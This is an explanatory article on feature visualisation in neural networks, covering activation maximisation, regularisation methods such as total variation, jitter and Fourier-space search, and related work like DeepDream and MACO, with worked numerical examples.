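# Feature visualisation: finding and showing what a neuron in a neural network detects

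## What it means to say that a neuron detects a feature

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a neuron in an artificial neural network responds to and showing it, most often as a picture. Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but they do not choose what its neurons come to respond to, and nobody can see it by reading the network's numbers. The best-known method, activation maximisation, computes an image that makes one neuron's output as large as possible. Other methods describe the neuron in words, compute a text instead of an image, or work from the network's weights. Most of the early work dealt with networks that classify photographs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count feature visualisation among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind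 a network's behaviour.

### A small image classifier

*CNN EXPLAINER* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents a teaching tool built around a network small enough to describe almost completely. The network, Tiny VGG, sorts 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs into ten everyday classes, including ladybugs, oranges, pizzas, koalas and school buses. It gets 70.8% of its validation photographs right.

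A neuron in such a network is one number computed from other numbers. In the first layer of Tiny VGG, a neuron takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour values each, multiplies the 27 values by 27 weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero:

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₇*x*₂₇ + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation for that photograph. Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay fixed, so the activation depends only on the photograph.

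The 27 weights form a filter, and the network applies the same filter at every position of the image. This gives a grid of neurons, called a channel or feature map. The channels at one stage of the computation make up a layer, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Tiny VGG has four of these convolutional layers. A pooling layer follows every second one and keeps only the largest value in each small block. The filters trim the edges of the grid and the pooling halves its side, which shrinks from 64 to 62, 60, 30, 28, 26 and finally 13. The last pooling layer has ten channels of 13 by 13 neurons, 1,690 in all, and each of these neurons depends on a patch of the photograph only 16 pixels wide. Ten output neurons turn the 1,690 activations into one score per class.

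Wang and colleagues call a whole channel a "neuron", but most papers use "neuron" for a single number and "unit" when either could be meant. The 169 neurons of one channel in the last pooling layer share their filters, so they respond to the same pattern in different places. Researchers therefore usually study the whole channel, using the sum or mean of its activations.

For a given photograph, the gradient of an activation is a list of numbers, one for each of the 12,288 colour values in the image. Each number is the rate at which the activation would rise if that colour value increased slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, whereas someone studying a finished network keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels.

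### What the word "detects" commits one to

Mathematically, a neuron is a function *f* that takes any input and returns a number. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a concept, such as "ladybug", as a function *c* of the input as well. Identifying the neuron then means searching a set of concepts *C* for the one that matches it best:

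*c*\* = the *c* in *C* that maximises sim(*f*, *c*)

Here "sim" is a measure of agreement, such as the correlation between the two functions. Under this definition, "this neuron detects ladybugs" is a claim about how the neuron behaves across inputs in general, so a neuron that fires for every ladybug and also for every pizza is not a ladybug detector.

Barez and colleagues require a neuron's activation to affect the model's output as well as match the presence of the feature. Their example is a neuron in a language model that stands for the word "blue". Its activation should be large whenever the word occurs and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering the activation by hand should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. A picture that strongly excites a neuron is evidence about what produces large activations, but it doesn't show what else excites the neuron or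 what later layers do with the activation.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows one in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. To address this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will have a single meaning. Most of these items do not closely match any single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, for 82% of the items sampled, the best-matching neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

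The word "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of it for single neurons, for directions in a layer's activations (weighted combinations of neurons) and for components of a larger mechanism. In feature visualisation, it usually has the older, plainer sense of a pattern or property of the inputs, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a wheel.

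### One photograph, or the neuron in general

Suppose that Tiny VGG receives a photograph of a ladybug on a leaf and gives "ladybug" the highest score. Suppose too that one channel in its last pooling layer, say channel 4, is very active. (The channel's behaviour is invented for illustration.)

To find which part of this photograph mattered, attribution methods score every pixel for its contribution to the output, or to the activation of channel 4. The scores form a heatmap laid over the photograph, perhaps bright on the wing cases and dark on the leaf. The heatmap would be different for another photograph.

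To find which photographs most strongly activate channel 4, researchers run a whole dataset of real photographs through the network, sort them by the channel's activation and keep the top few. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes nine as a common choice. A person then has to look at these top-activating examples and work out what they share.

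Feature visualisation tries to find the pattern that channel 4 responds to across different photographs. The result might be a computed texture of black dots on red that matches no real photograph. Olah and colleagues point out that some authors have used "feature visualization" for what is now called attribution, so the term can be ambiguous in older papers.

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) surveys 67 interactive systems for explaining neural networks. It sorts the explanations, including those these methods produce, into five categories, each tied to a question.

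| Category | What the user wants to know | For the ladybug photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input drove the prediction? | A heatmap over the beetle and the leaf |
| Learned features | What has the network learned in training? | The pattern that excites channel 4 |
| Explanations by examples | Which samples does the network treat as similar? | Training photographs with nearly the same activations |
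| Counterfactuals | What would have to change for a different outcome? | The smallest edit that turns "ladybug" into "orange" |
| Model behaviour | How does the network react in a given kind of situation? | Activation patterns common to all misclassified ladybugs |

Feature visualisation belongs to the category of learned features. La Rosa and colleagues describe these methods as global, because they characterise part of the network over many inputs, and as post hoc, because they apply to a network that was not built to produce explanations. Unlike attribution, even when averaged over a whole dataset, they make no reference to a prediction. For example, channel 4 may respond to dots on red whether or not this ever raises the score for "ladybug".

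Top-activating examples also fall under learned features in this scheme, not under explanation by examples, because the search for them starts from a neuron, whereas an explanation by examples starts from one input and looks for its neighbours. Output neurons fit the scheme less neatly. An output neuron's feature is its class, so a picture computed for the "ladybug" output does in a sense concern the network's predictions, though not any particular prediction.

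### Why examples can mislead

Ladybugs tend to sit on leaves, so the nine photographs that activate channel 4 most strongly might all show a red beetle on a green leaf. The channel could be responding to beetles, to leaves, or only to red next to green, and more photographs of the same kind will not show which. Molnar makes this point in *Learned Features* with the example of a dog and a tennis ball that often appear together.

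A classifier whose ladybug score depends on a channel that detects leaves will do badly with a ladybug on a windowsill, and the top-activating photographs would not reveal this weakness.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues had already raised related complaints in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009): it is unclear how many examples to keep for each neuron and how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each input contributes to the activation. Nguyen and colleagues add that the dataset may lack the most informative images because the space of possible images is so vast.

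A computed image avoids the leaf problem, at least in principle. The computation adds whatever raises the activation, so if leaves have no effect on channel 4, they should not appear. Olah and colleagues' main argument for computing images is that doing so separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause.

They also describe the opposite case, in which a single computed image was misleading and photographs from the dataset provided the check. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the computed image had eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might well have concluded that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When they computed several images that were forced to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit was responding to fur texture. Real photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog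 fur. This is a good reason to look at both computed images and photographs.

### Degrees of independence from the data

People often describe feature visualisation as independent of specific inputs. That is true to a greater or lesser extent depending on the method.

The most independent picture starts from random noise and uses only the network. Photographs shaped the network's weights during training, but none enters this computation. The result is usually unreadable. Nguyen and colleagues computed such an image for the "bell pepper" output of a network called CaffeNet. The network classified the image as a bell pepper, but it looked like noise to people.

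Researchers constrain the search using information from real images. A constraint can be a rough statistical fact, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, or it can be a second network, trained to produce realistic photographs, that restricts the search to images of that kind. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a spectrum from no constraint at all to plain dataset examples. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic, but they also raise the risk of bringing back the misleading correlations that feature visualisation was meant to avoid. If the second network's training images showed ladybugs only on leaves, it may well add a leaf that has no effect on channel 4, and the viewer cannot easily tell which of the two networks the leaf came from.

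A general description based on many examples is also independent of any single photograph. Network Dissection, which Molnar explains in detail, uses 60,000 images in which people have labelled over 1,000 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. It records where in each image a channel is highly active and assigns the channel the concept whose labelled regions overlap best with those places. The resulting label, such as "dog", still depends on the collection, since a channel can never receive a label for something that nobody marked. Pixel-level labels can help to tell the beetle from the leaf even when the two always occur together, provided that somebody outlined both.

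### From preferred stimuli to computed images

The practice of describing a neuron by what excites it comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals circular spots of light and dark, but the cells did not respond. In 1958, after several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell began firing rapidly. *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel as saying that it "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the glass slide carrying the dot had cast a faint line across the retina. The cell responded to lines at that angle, and the dot was irrelevant. Neuroscientists call an image that excites a cell in this way its preferred stimulus. Later work found cells further along the visual pathway whose preferred stimulus is a face, or even one particular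 actress.

Experimenters can show a neuron only a limited set of images, chosen by theory, intuition or luck, and *XDream* points out that an untried image may activate it more strongly than any of them. Results from broad image sets also don't fit neat categories. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* describes how a single visual neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, much like the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

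An artificial network is easier to study in this respect than a brain, because all its weights are known and anyone can compute its gradients. Erhan and colleagues made use of this in 2009. They considered it needlessly restrictive to search only the training or test set, so they searched all possible inputs of a fixed overall magnitude for the one that maximises a chosen neuron's activation. Without a fixed magnitude, scaling up the pixel values could raise the activation indefinitely. For a neuron in the first layer, the best input is proportional to the neuron's filter, so it can be read from the weights. For deeper neurons, they had to search by following the gradient, changing the input step by step to increase the activation.

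Erhan and colleagues used networks that were small by later standards, trained on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. They compared the computed images with whole sample inputs that they drew from one of the networks while holding the neuron switched on. The samples looked like digits and the computed images more like parts of digits, so a person had to decide what the samples had in common and which digits would fit the computed images. They regarded the two methods as complementary, and expected the study of single units to have limits, as it does in the brain.

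Neuroscientists have since used computed images to study living neurons in the laboratory. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a living cell, so *XDream* uses an evolutionary search instead. A generator network produces images, and the search improves them in real time according to how strongly the cell fires.

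## Computing the input that excites a neuron most

In an artificial network, activation maximisation can follow the gradient uphill. If *a*(*x*) is the activation that an input *x* produces in the chosen neuron, the method looks for

*x*\* = argmax *a*(*x*)

where "argmax" stands for the input that gives the largest value. In Tiny VGG, *x* is a list of 12,288 colour values, so trying every combination is out of the question.

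### The procedure

1. Fix the weights of the trained network.
2. Fill the image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and record the neuron's activation.
4. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every colour value, working backwards through the layers.
5. Change each colour value slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when the activation passes a chosen threshold, hardly rises any more, or has had a set number of rounds.

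Each round updates the image by the rule

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

where *η* is the step size, which the experimenter finds by trial. Erhan and colleagues drew each starting pixel at random between 0 and 1, and after every update they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the images in the dataset. One step size worked for all the neurons in a layer. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the search ran for 2,560 steps.

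Erhan and colleagues maximised the neuron's weighted sum plus bias, rather than the final output computed from it. This helps with neurons like those in Tiny VGG, which output zero when the sum is negative. If the starting noise gives a negative sum, small changes to the image leave the output at zero. The gradient of the output is then zero too, so a search that maximised the output could not start.

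A single gradient can also be used for attribution, without the search. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score at a real photograph and displayed its size at each pixel as a heatmap. Activation maximisation instead changes the image repeatedly and recomputes the gradient after each change.

### A neuron that can be solved by hand

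Take a neuron with three inputs and the weights (3, 4, 0), and leave out the bias:

*a*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 0*x*₃

If only inputs of length 1 are allowed, meaning that *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃² = 1, the input (1, 0, 0) gives an activation of 3, and (0, 1, 0) gives 4. The highest activation comes from (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

For a neuron with weights (3, 4, 0), the input of length 1 that produces the highest activation is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation equals the length of the weight vector, times the length of the input, times the cosine of the angle between them. The two lengths are fixed at 5 and 1, so the activation is highest when the cosine reaches its maximum of 1, which happens when the input points in the same direction as the weights. Dividing the weights by their length, 5, gives that input. The third value is zero because any other value would use up some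 of the permitted length without adding to the activation.

The search finds the same answer. The gradient of this neuron is (3, 4, 0) at every input. Starting from (0, 0, 1), where the activation is 0, a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.3, 0.4, 1). Scaling this back to length 1 gives roughly (0.27, 0.36, 0.89), with an activation of 2.24. The next four steps raise the activation to 3.64, 4.36, 4.71 and 4.87. Without the scaling, every step would add 2.5 to the activation and the search would never end.

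For the same reason, we can visualise a first-layer filter without a search, by displaying its weights as an image. The 27 weights of a Tiny VGG filter, for example, form a 3-by-3 patch of colour.

### Why deeper neurons need a search

Deeper neurons have no such filter, because the gradient changes with the image. Suppose neuron P has weights (3, 4, 0), neuron Q has weights (−3, −4, 0), and both replace negative sums with zero. They respond to opposite patterns, such as a light line on a dark background and a dark line on a light one. (Inputs can be negative because many networks subtract the average image first.) A neuron in the next layer adds P's activation to half of Q's.

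At (0.6, 0.8, 0), P's activation is 5 and Q's is 0, so the deeper neuron's is 5. At (−0.6, −0.8, 0), P's activation is 0 and Q's is 5, so the deeper neuron's is 2.5. The gradient is (3, 4, 0) wherever P is active and (−1.5, −2, 0) wherever Q is active. A search that starts where Q is active climbs to 2.5 and stops, because any small change of direction lowers the activation. This is a local maximum, and the gradient there contains no information about the higher maximum at (0.6, 0.8, 0).

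Before 2009, other researchers tried to avoid the search by adding up the first-layer filters, each weighted by the strength of its connection to the deeper neuron. Erhan and colleagues showed that, for a second-layer neuron, this sum points roughly in the direction of the gradient as long as the first-layer neurons' outputs can still change appreciably (that is, the neurons are not saturated). In their comparison, the weighted sums tended to be less sharp than the results of activation maximisation and to show only parts of the same features.

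They also tested how much the starting noise matters, using nine random starts per neuron. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same image and similar activations, even for neurons in the third layer. They then fed each computed image to the other neurons and found that it mostly excited the neuron it was made for. When they moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, the search no longer settled on a single maximum. They suggested that the smaller images were an easy case.

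On much larger networks, Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often still give similar images. This suggests that the results are repeatable, but it can't show that the search has found the highest maximum. All the starts may lead to the same local maximum, and other maxima may show different kinds of input that excite the neuron.

### Choosing what to maximise

The same procedure works for any number the network computes, as long as that number has a usable gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes the usual choices.

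| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the image tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Its activation at one position | The pattern, in one patch of the image |
| Channel | The sum or mean over all positions | The pattern, repeated across the image |
| Whole layer | The sum of all squared activations | A mixture of whatever the layer responds to |
| Class score | The output neuron's value before softmax | Things that count as evidence for the class |
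| Class probability | The value after softmax | Things that favour the class over the others |

A neuron in the last pooling layer of Tiny VGG depends on a patch of the image 16 pixels wide. When that neuron is maximised, the gradient is zero outside the patch, so the rest of the image stays as noise. Maximising the whole channel changes the entire image. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses the channel objective.

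An experimenter can also combine objectives. Nguyen and colleagues suggest raising the "impala" output while lowering the "hartebeest" output, to find out how a network tells two similar antelopes apart.

### Class scores and class probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues believed they were the first to apply activation maximisation to a large classifier of photographs, trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The network was trained with labels, so each class had its own output neuron and it was easy to choose which one to maximise. They started from an image of zeros, maximised the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values, and added the average training image to the result. Each resulting image showed different aspects of a class's appearance together.

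They used the score *S*, the raw value of the output neuron. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*P*(class *c*) = exp(*S*꜀) / (sum of exp(*S*ⱼ) over all classes *j*)

Suppose there are only three classes, ladybug, orange and pizza, and each has a score of 2. The probability of "ladybug" is then one third. Raising the ladybug score to 5 lifts the probability to 91%. Lowering the other two scores to −1 instead also lifts it to 91%, without adding anything ladybug-like to the image. Simonyan and colleagues chose not to maximise probabilities for this reason. When they tried it, the results were not visually prominent.

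Another possible explanation is that softmax makes the search harder. Nguyen and colleagues write the gradient of the probability as the probability itself times a difference, which is the gradient of the class score minus a weighted average of the gradients of all the scores. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the probability may start near 0.001, which makes the steps tiny.

Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this multiplier but still rewards suppressing other classes, so it should help to separate the two explanations. Olah and colleagues found that a reformulation of this kind did no better than raw probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm works well, but their system also used a learned image model to keep the images realistic. Suppression may do less harm when the search has fewer meaningless images to choose from, though neither result establishes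 this.

Raw scores also have a weakness. An image computed to raise the "hartebeest" score will probably raise the "impala" score too, possibly to a higher value. The image shows fairly well what excites the hartebeest output, but it is a poor guide to what distinguishes that output from the impala output.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) showed in *Inceptionism* that class images can expose a fault in what a network has learned. Their images for "dumbbell" always showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. The arm helped raise the score, unlike a leaf that just happens to be in a photograph of a ladybug.

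### DeepDream

Mordvintsev and colleagues also tried not choosing a feature in advance. They picked a layer and changed an existing photograph to strengthen whatever that layer was already responding to. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced whole objects. In a photograph of clouds, a shape slightly like a bird became more like one with each round of changes, until a detailed bird appeared.

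The layer objective causes this feedback. The gradient of a squared activation *a*² is 2*a* ∂*a*/∂*x*, so a neuron that is already very active influences the next change to the input more than one that is barely active, and the gap between their activations widens with each round.

The result depends on the network's training and on the starting photograph. Animals kept appearing because the training images were mostly of animals, and horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas. Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from noise, using a network trained on photographs of places, and repeatedly zoomed in on the result to get an endless stream of scenes. Two weeks later, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) released the code, which let users choose the layer, the number of rounds and the zoom for their own pictures. The images became popular as art, but they are fairly loose evidence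 about a network because they mix the features of many neurons with the content of the starting photograph.

### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

The procedure does not require a convolutional network. A vision transformer divides a photograph into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Every layer recomputes each token using information from all the others. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) treated each position in the token as a channel, combined its values across all the tokens, and maximised the result over 1,000 steps. They did this for a transformer called ViT-B/16 and ran the equivalent search on three convolutional networks, each time constraining the image to keep it readable.

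For the "ladybug" output, all four networks gave red and black spotted patterns. The transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Inside the transformer, the first two layers gave fine dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were complex and spread across the whole image. Zhu and Cangelosi report that the search gets harder as models grow. They also see a trend towards more abstract images in larger models, but four networks are too few to establish one, especially as the largest by far, with 86 million weights, is also the only transformer.

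The target can also be an item in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the original network's activations. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained one on the 512 activations near the output of ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier. He then maximised a dictionary item strongly associated with photographs of golf balls, following the gradient back through the autoencoder and the classifier to the pixels. The image started as noise and developed circular shapes, then the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik, too, used penalties and small random shifts of the image to suppress noise.

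### Why the plain method produces noise

Without such measures, the search produces a noisy image. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that a search for "banana" didn't work well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. According to Olah and colleagues, even a carefully tuned step size leaves noise. A long search tends to bring out some of what the neuron detects, but high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next, dominate the image.

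Part of the cause seems to be how networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Many networks move their filters two pixels at a time, which is called a strided convolution. A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under only one. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from every position that covers it, so every other pixel tends to receive twice as much. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) point out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that the factor is four in two dimensions. Each update adds this uneven gradient to the image, and a checkerboard builds up.

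Max pooling, which Tiny VGG uses, has a similar effect because only the largest value in each block (one of four, for example) receives any gradient.

Experiments support both mechanisms. Odena and colleagues ran DeepDream with the image in a fixed position and got severe checkerboards. When they shifted the image at every step, so that the uneven pixels fell in different places, the artefacts partly cancelled out. *Saliency strikes back* (2023), a study of attribution methods, measured the gradients directly. It reports a jump in high-frequency content at each max-pooling operation, and a clear difference when average pooling is used instead.

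Changing these operations may not be enough. Odena and colleagues examined image-generating networks, which use the same arithmetic in the forward pass, and found that filters with perfectly even overlap often learn weights that cause similar artefacts. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency components. For example, the derivative of sin(*kx*) is *k* cos(*kx*), so faster ripples have larger derivatives. The theorem concerns ripples in the network's output as its input varies, not stripes in an image, so it does not by itself explain the checkerboards. Olah and colleagues say that the high-frequency patterns are still not fully understood.

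### The link with adversarial examples

A search that starts from a real photograph and raises the score of a wrong class can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. Nguyen and colleagues mention a slightly altered image of a school bus that a network labelled "ostrich".

Changes too small to notice in any single pixel can add up across an image. For example, a linear neuron might be connected to all 12,288 colour values of a Tiny VGG photograph, with every weight equal to either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each colour value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the activation by about 12.3.

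Zhu and Cangelosi used activation maximisation in this way. They raised the score of a chosen wrong class for 30 steps, keeping each colour value within 0.01 of the original for the convolutional network ResNet50V2 and within 0.05 for the transformer. The altered images included a ladybug that the network classified as a monarch butterfly and a pineapple that it classified as a ladybug. The changes computed for the transformer had a visible grid pattern, which they tentatively attribute to the way it divides the image into patches. So high-frequency patterns can also arise in a network with neither overlapping strided filters nor max pooling.

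An unconstrained search can succeed even when the image it produces is unreadable. The image still excites the neuron, often very strongly. The formula for *x*\* ranges over all possible inputs, and almost none of them look like photographs.

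## Keeping the image readable without a learned image model

### Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

One remedy for high-frequency noise is to subtract a penalty from the activation, so that the search looks for

*x*\* = argmax [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)]

Here *R*(*x*) measures how noisy the image is, and the weight *λ* sets how much the noise counts. A common choice for *R* is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels.

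For example, a neuron might have weights (0.25, −2.25, 2.25, −0.25) on a row of four pixels, each dark (−1) or light (1). The checkerboard (1, −1, 1, −1) gives the highest possible activation because it matches the sign of every weight.

| Image | Activation | Total variation | Activation − 0.5 × total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (1, −1, 1, −1) | 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 |
| Edge (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 |
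| Uniform (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty weight of 0.5, the edge wins by 3 to 2, and no other row of dark and light pixels scores higher. The edge wins for any weight between 0.25 and 2. Above 2, the uniform row wins, although it doesn't excite the neuron at all. The picture therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of weight as well as on the neuron.

Total variation also penalises real detail. The checkerboard loses 3 points even if its stripes are the weave of a cloth that the neuron responds to, and the edge still loses 1.

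Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, give a more general formula. If *h* and *v* are a pixel's differences from its neighbours to the right and below, then

*R*(*x*) = sum over all pixels of (*h*² + *v*²)^(*β*/2)

up to a constant. Setting *β* = 1 gives the total variation of the example. An abrupt edge then costs exactly as much as a gradual ramp such as (−1, −⅓, ⅓, 1), because only the overall rise counts. When Mahendran and Vedaldi used this setting to reconstruct a photograph from a network's activations, isolated spikes appeared in the result. With *β* = 2 the edge costs 4 and the ramp only 1.33. That removed the spikes but made the image blurrier, and they accepted the blur.

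*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports fairly good images from total variation alone, with 100 rounds of smoothing for every round of raising the activation.

A penalty also amounts to an assumption about what images look like. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximising *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*) is the same as maximising exp(*a*(*x*)) × exp(−*λR*(*x*)), where the second factor acts as an image prior. If the penalty is total variation, this prior gives smooth images a high probability and busy ones a low probability, whatever the neuron responds to. Smoothness in the final picture may therefore come from the prior.

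### Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image

Another approach is to look for an image that still excites the neuron after small movements. The search then maximises an average over random transformations *τ*:

*x*\* = argmax E[*a*(*τ*(*x*))]

Each step draws one transformation at random, applies it to the image and follows the resulting gradient, rather than computing this average in full. Random shifts are called jitter.

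Suppose the four-pixel neuron receives input from part of a longer row. If the row consists entirely of one-pixel stripes, a one-pixel shift swaps light and dark, and the neuron's weighted sum drops from 5 to −5. The average over the two positions is 0. If the row is an edge between a long dark stretch and a long light one, the sum drops from 4 to −0.5, so the average is 1.75. The edge again scores higher, this time without any explicit measure of noise.

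Changes of scale work similarly. When an image is enlarged by 5%, a point 20 pixels from the centre moves by one pixel. This is enough to swap the stripes there but barely alters a large outline.

A whole channel's activation is already summed over all positions, so jitter helps mainly by moving the uneven gradients that strides and pooling cause. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise see jitter as a way to counteract the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers. In their images for the "tree frog" output of the classifier AlexNet, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

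At each step in making its images, *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

### Blurring the image or blurring the gradient

Blurring can act as a penalty or only change the path the search takes, depending on what the experimenter blurs. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes a method that blurs the image after every step, with a radius of 0.3 pixels. The method also shrinks all pixel values a little each time and, in one version, sets the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero.

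An image can be described as a sum of waves, from long ones that span the whole picture to ripples two pixels long. A blur reduces the amplitude of the shortest waves most. *Feature Visualization* points out that this is equivalent to penalising the squared amplitude of each wave, with a larger weight for shorter waves.

Suppose each step adds 1 unit of fine ripple and the blur then removes a tenth of the total. The ripple levels off at 9 units, where each step adds 1 and the blur removes 1. Smaller steps add less ripple, so the level is lower and the same blur has a stronger effect.

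Blurring the gradient instead only slows the build-up of ripple. If a tenth of the ripple in each step gets through, the image gains 0.1 units per step, reaches 9 units after 90 steps and continues to gain ripple for as long as the gradient adds it.

Rescaling the gradient in this way is called preconditioning. It can change which local maximum the search reaches, but it doesn't move the maxima or change their heights, because the gradient is zero at a local maximum and stays zero after rescaling.

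The gradient of the four-pixel neuron equals the edge plus 1.25 times the checkerboard. A deeper neuron could have the same gradient at the starting image and a local maximum near each of the two patterns. Ordinary steps would then lead mainly towards the checkerboard. If the search halves the checkerboard component of every step, the first step contains more of the edge (1 to 0.625), and the search will probably end near the edge. The checkerboard still has the higher activation, whereas a penalty would have given the edge the higher overall score.

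In practice, the difference between preconditioning and a penalty is less clear. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning leads to different maxima or just speeds up the search. Its images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the searches had not finished. But even with no other constraints, preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. If a search stops early, slow-growing ripples stay small, and the result can look much as it would with a penalty.

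### Searching in Fourier space

An experimenter can also build the preconditioning into the way the image is represented. The Fourier transform, written *F*, describes an image by one complex number for each wave. *Feature Visualization* runs the search on these numbers and converts them back to pixels at each step:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*w* · *z*)

The search changes *z* and keeps the weights *w* fixed. These weights are large for slow waves and small for fast ones, as in natural images. If a fast wave has a weight of 0.1 and a slow one has a weight of 1, plain gradient steps change the fast wave 100 times more slowly, because its gradient for *z* is ten times smaller and any change in its *z* has a tenth of the effect on the image.

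Waves are better variables than pixels because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so changing one pixel alone is unnatural. If the correlation between neighbours is the same everywhere in the image, the waves are uncorrelated and the search can adjust each one separately.

The red, green and blue values at a pixel are also correlated, and the Fourier transform doesn't remove that correlation. Olah and colleagues measured it in the training photographs and used it to define three uncorrelated colour coordinates. They found that images computed with both the Fourier and colour changes looked much better and developed faster, but cautioned that fair comparisons are difficult because each version needs its own settings. Zhu and Cangelosi also searched in Fourier space.

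### Choosing among the constraints

The best combination of methods varies with the target. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) tested these methods on Stable Diffusion, an image-generating network, and searched its compressed image representation instead of pixels. Preconditioning by frequency improved or matched the results in nearly every comparison. Ordinary channels also benefited from mild total variation and gradient blurring. Features from a sparse autoencoder did better without those two methods and with a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the compressed values normal.

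For one autoencoder item, weak constraints produced a muddy texture, while stronger random transformations produced an image of cables, which also appeared in the item's top-activating examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the stronger constraint helped the search leave an uninformative local maximum. But they chose their settings by eye, from a small set of channels and items, and choosing the settings that give the most recognisable pictures risks favouring recognisability over accuracy. The match with real examples is therefore better evidence of what the item detects than the clarity of the image.

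The constraints alone were also not enough. In the channels and items tested, every search from random noise ended in noise, so the searches started instead from images that Stable Diffusion had generated with the target feature artificially strengthened.

### MACO: fixing the amount of each frequency

Fourier weights slow the build-up of high-frequency noise but do not exclude it, and it still appears in images from newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues computed ten Fourier-space images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes and averaged the amount of each frequency in them. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs from ImageNet, the dataset that defines the classes. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They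 suspect that the weights stop working in very deep networks, and report that extra transformations did not help.

Their method, MACO, fixes the amount of each frequency in advance. Any complex number *z* can be written as *re*^(*iφ*). For a wave in an image, the magnitude *r* is its strength and the phase *φ* determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs, and the search changes only the phases:

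*φ*\* = argmax E[*a*(*τ*(*F*⁻¹(*re*^(*iφ*))))], where *r* is the average of |*F*(*x*)| over the photographs

The finished image is *F*⁻¹(*re*^(*iφ*\*)).

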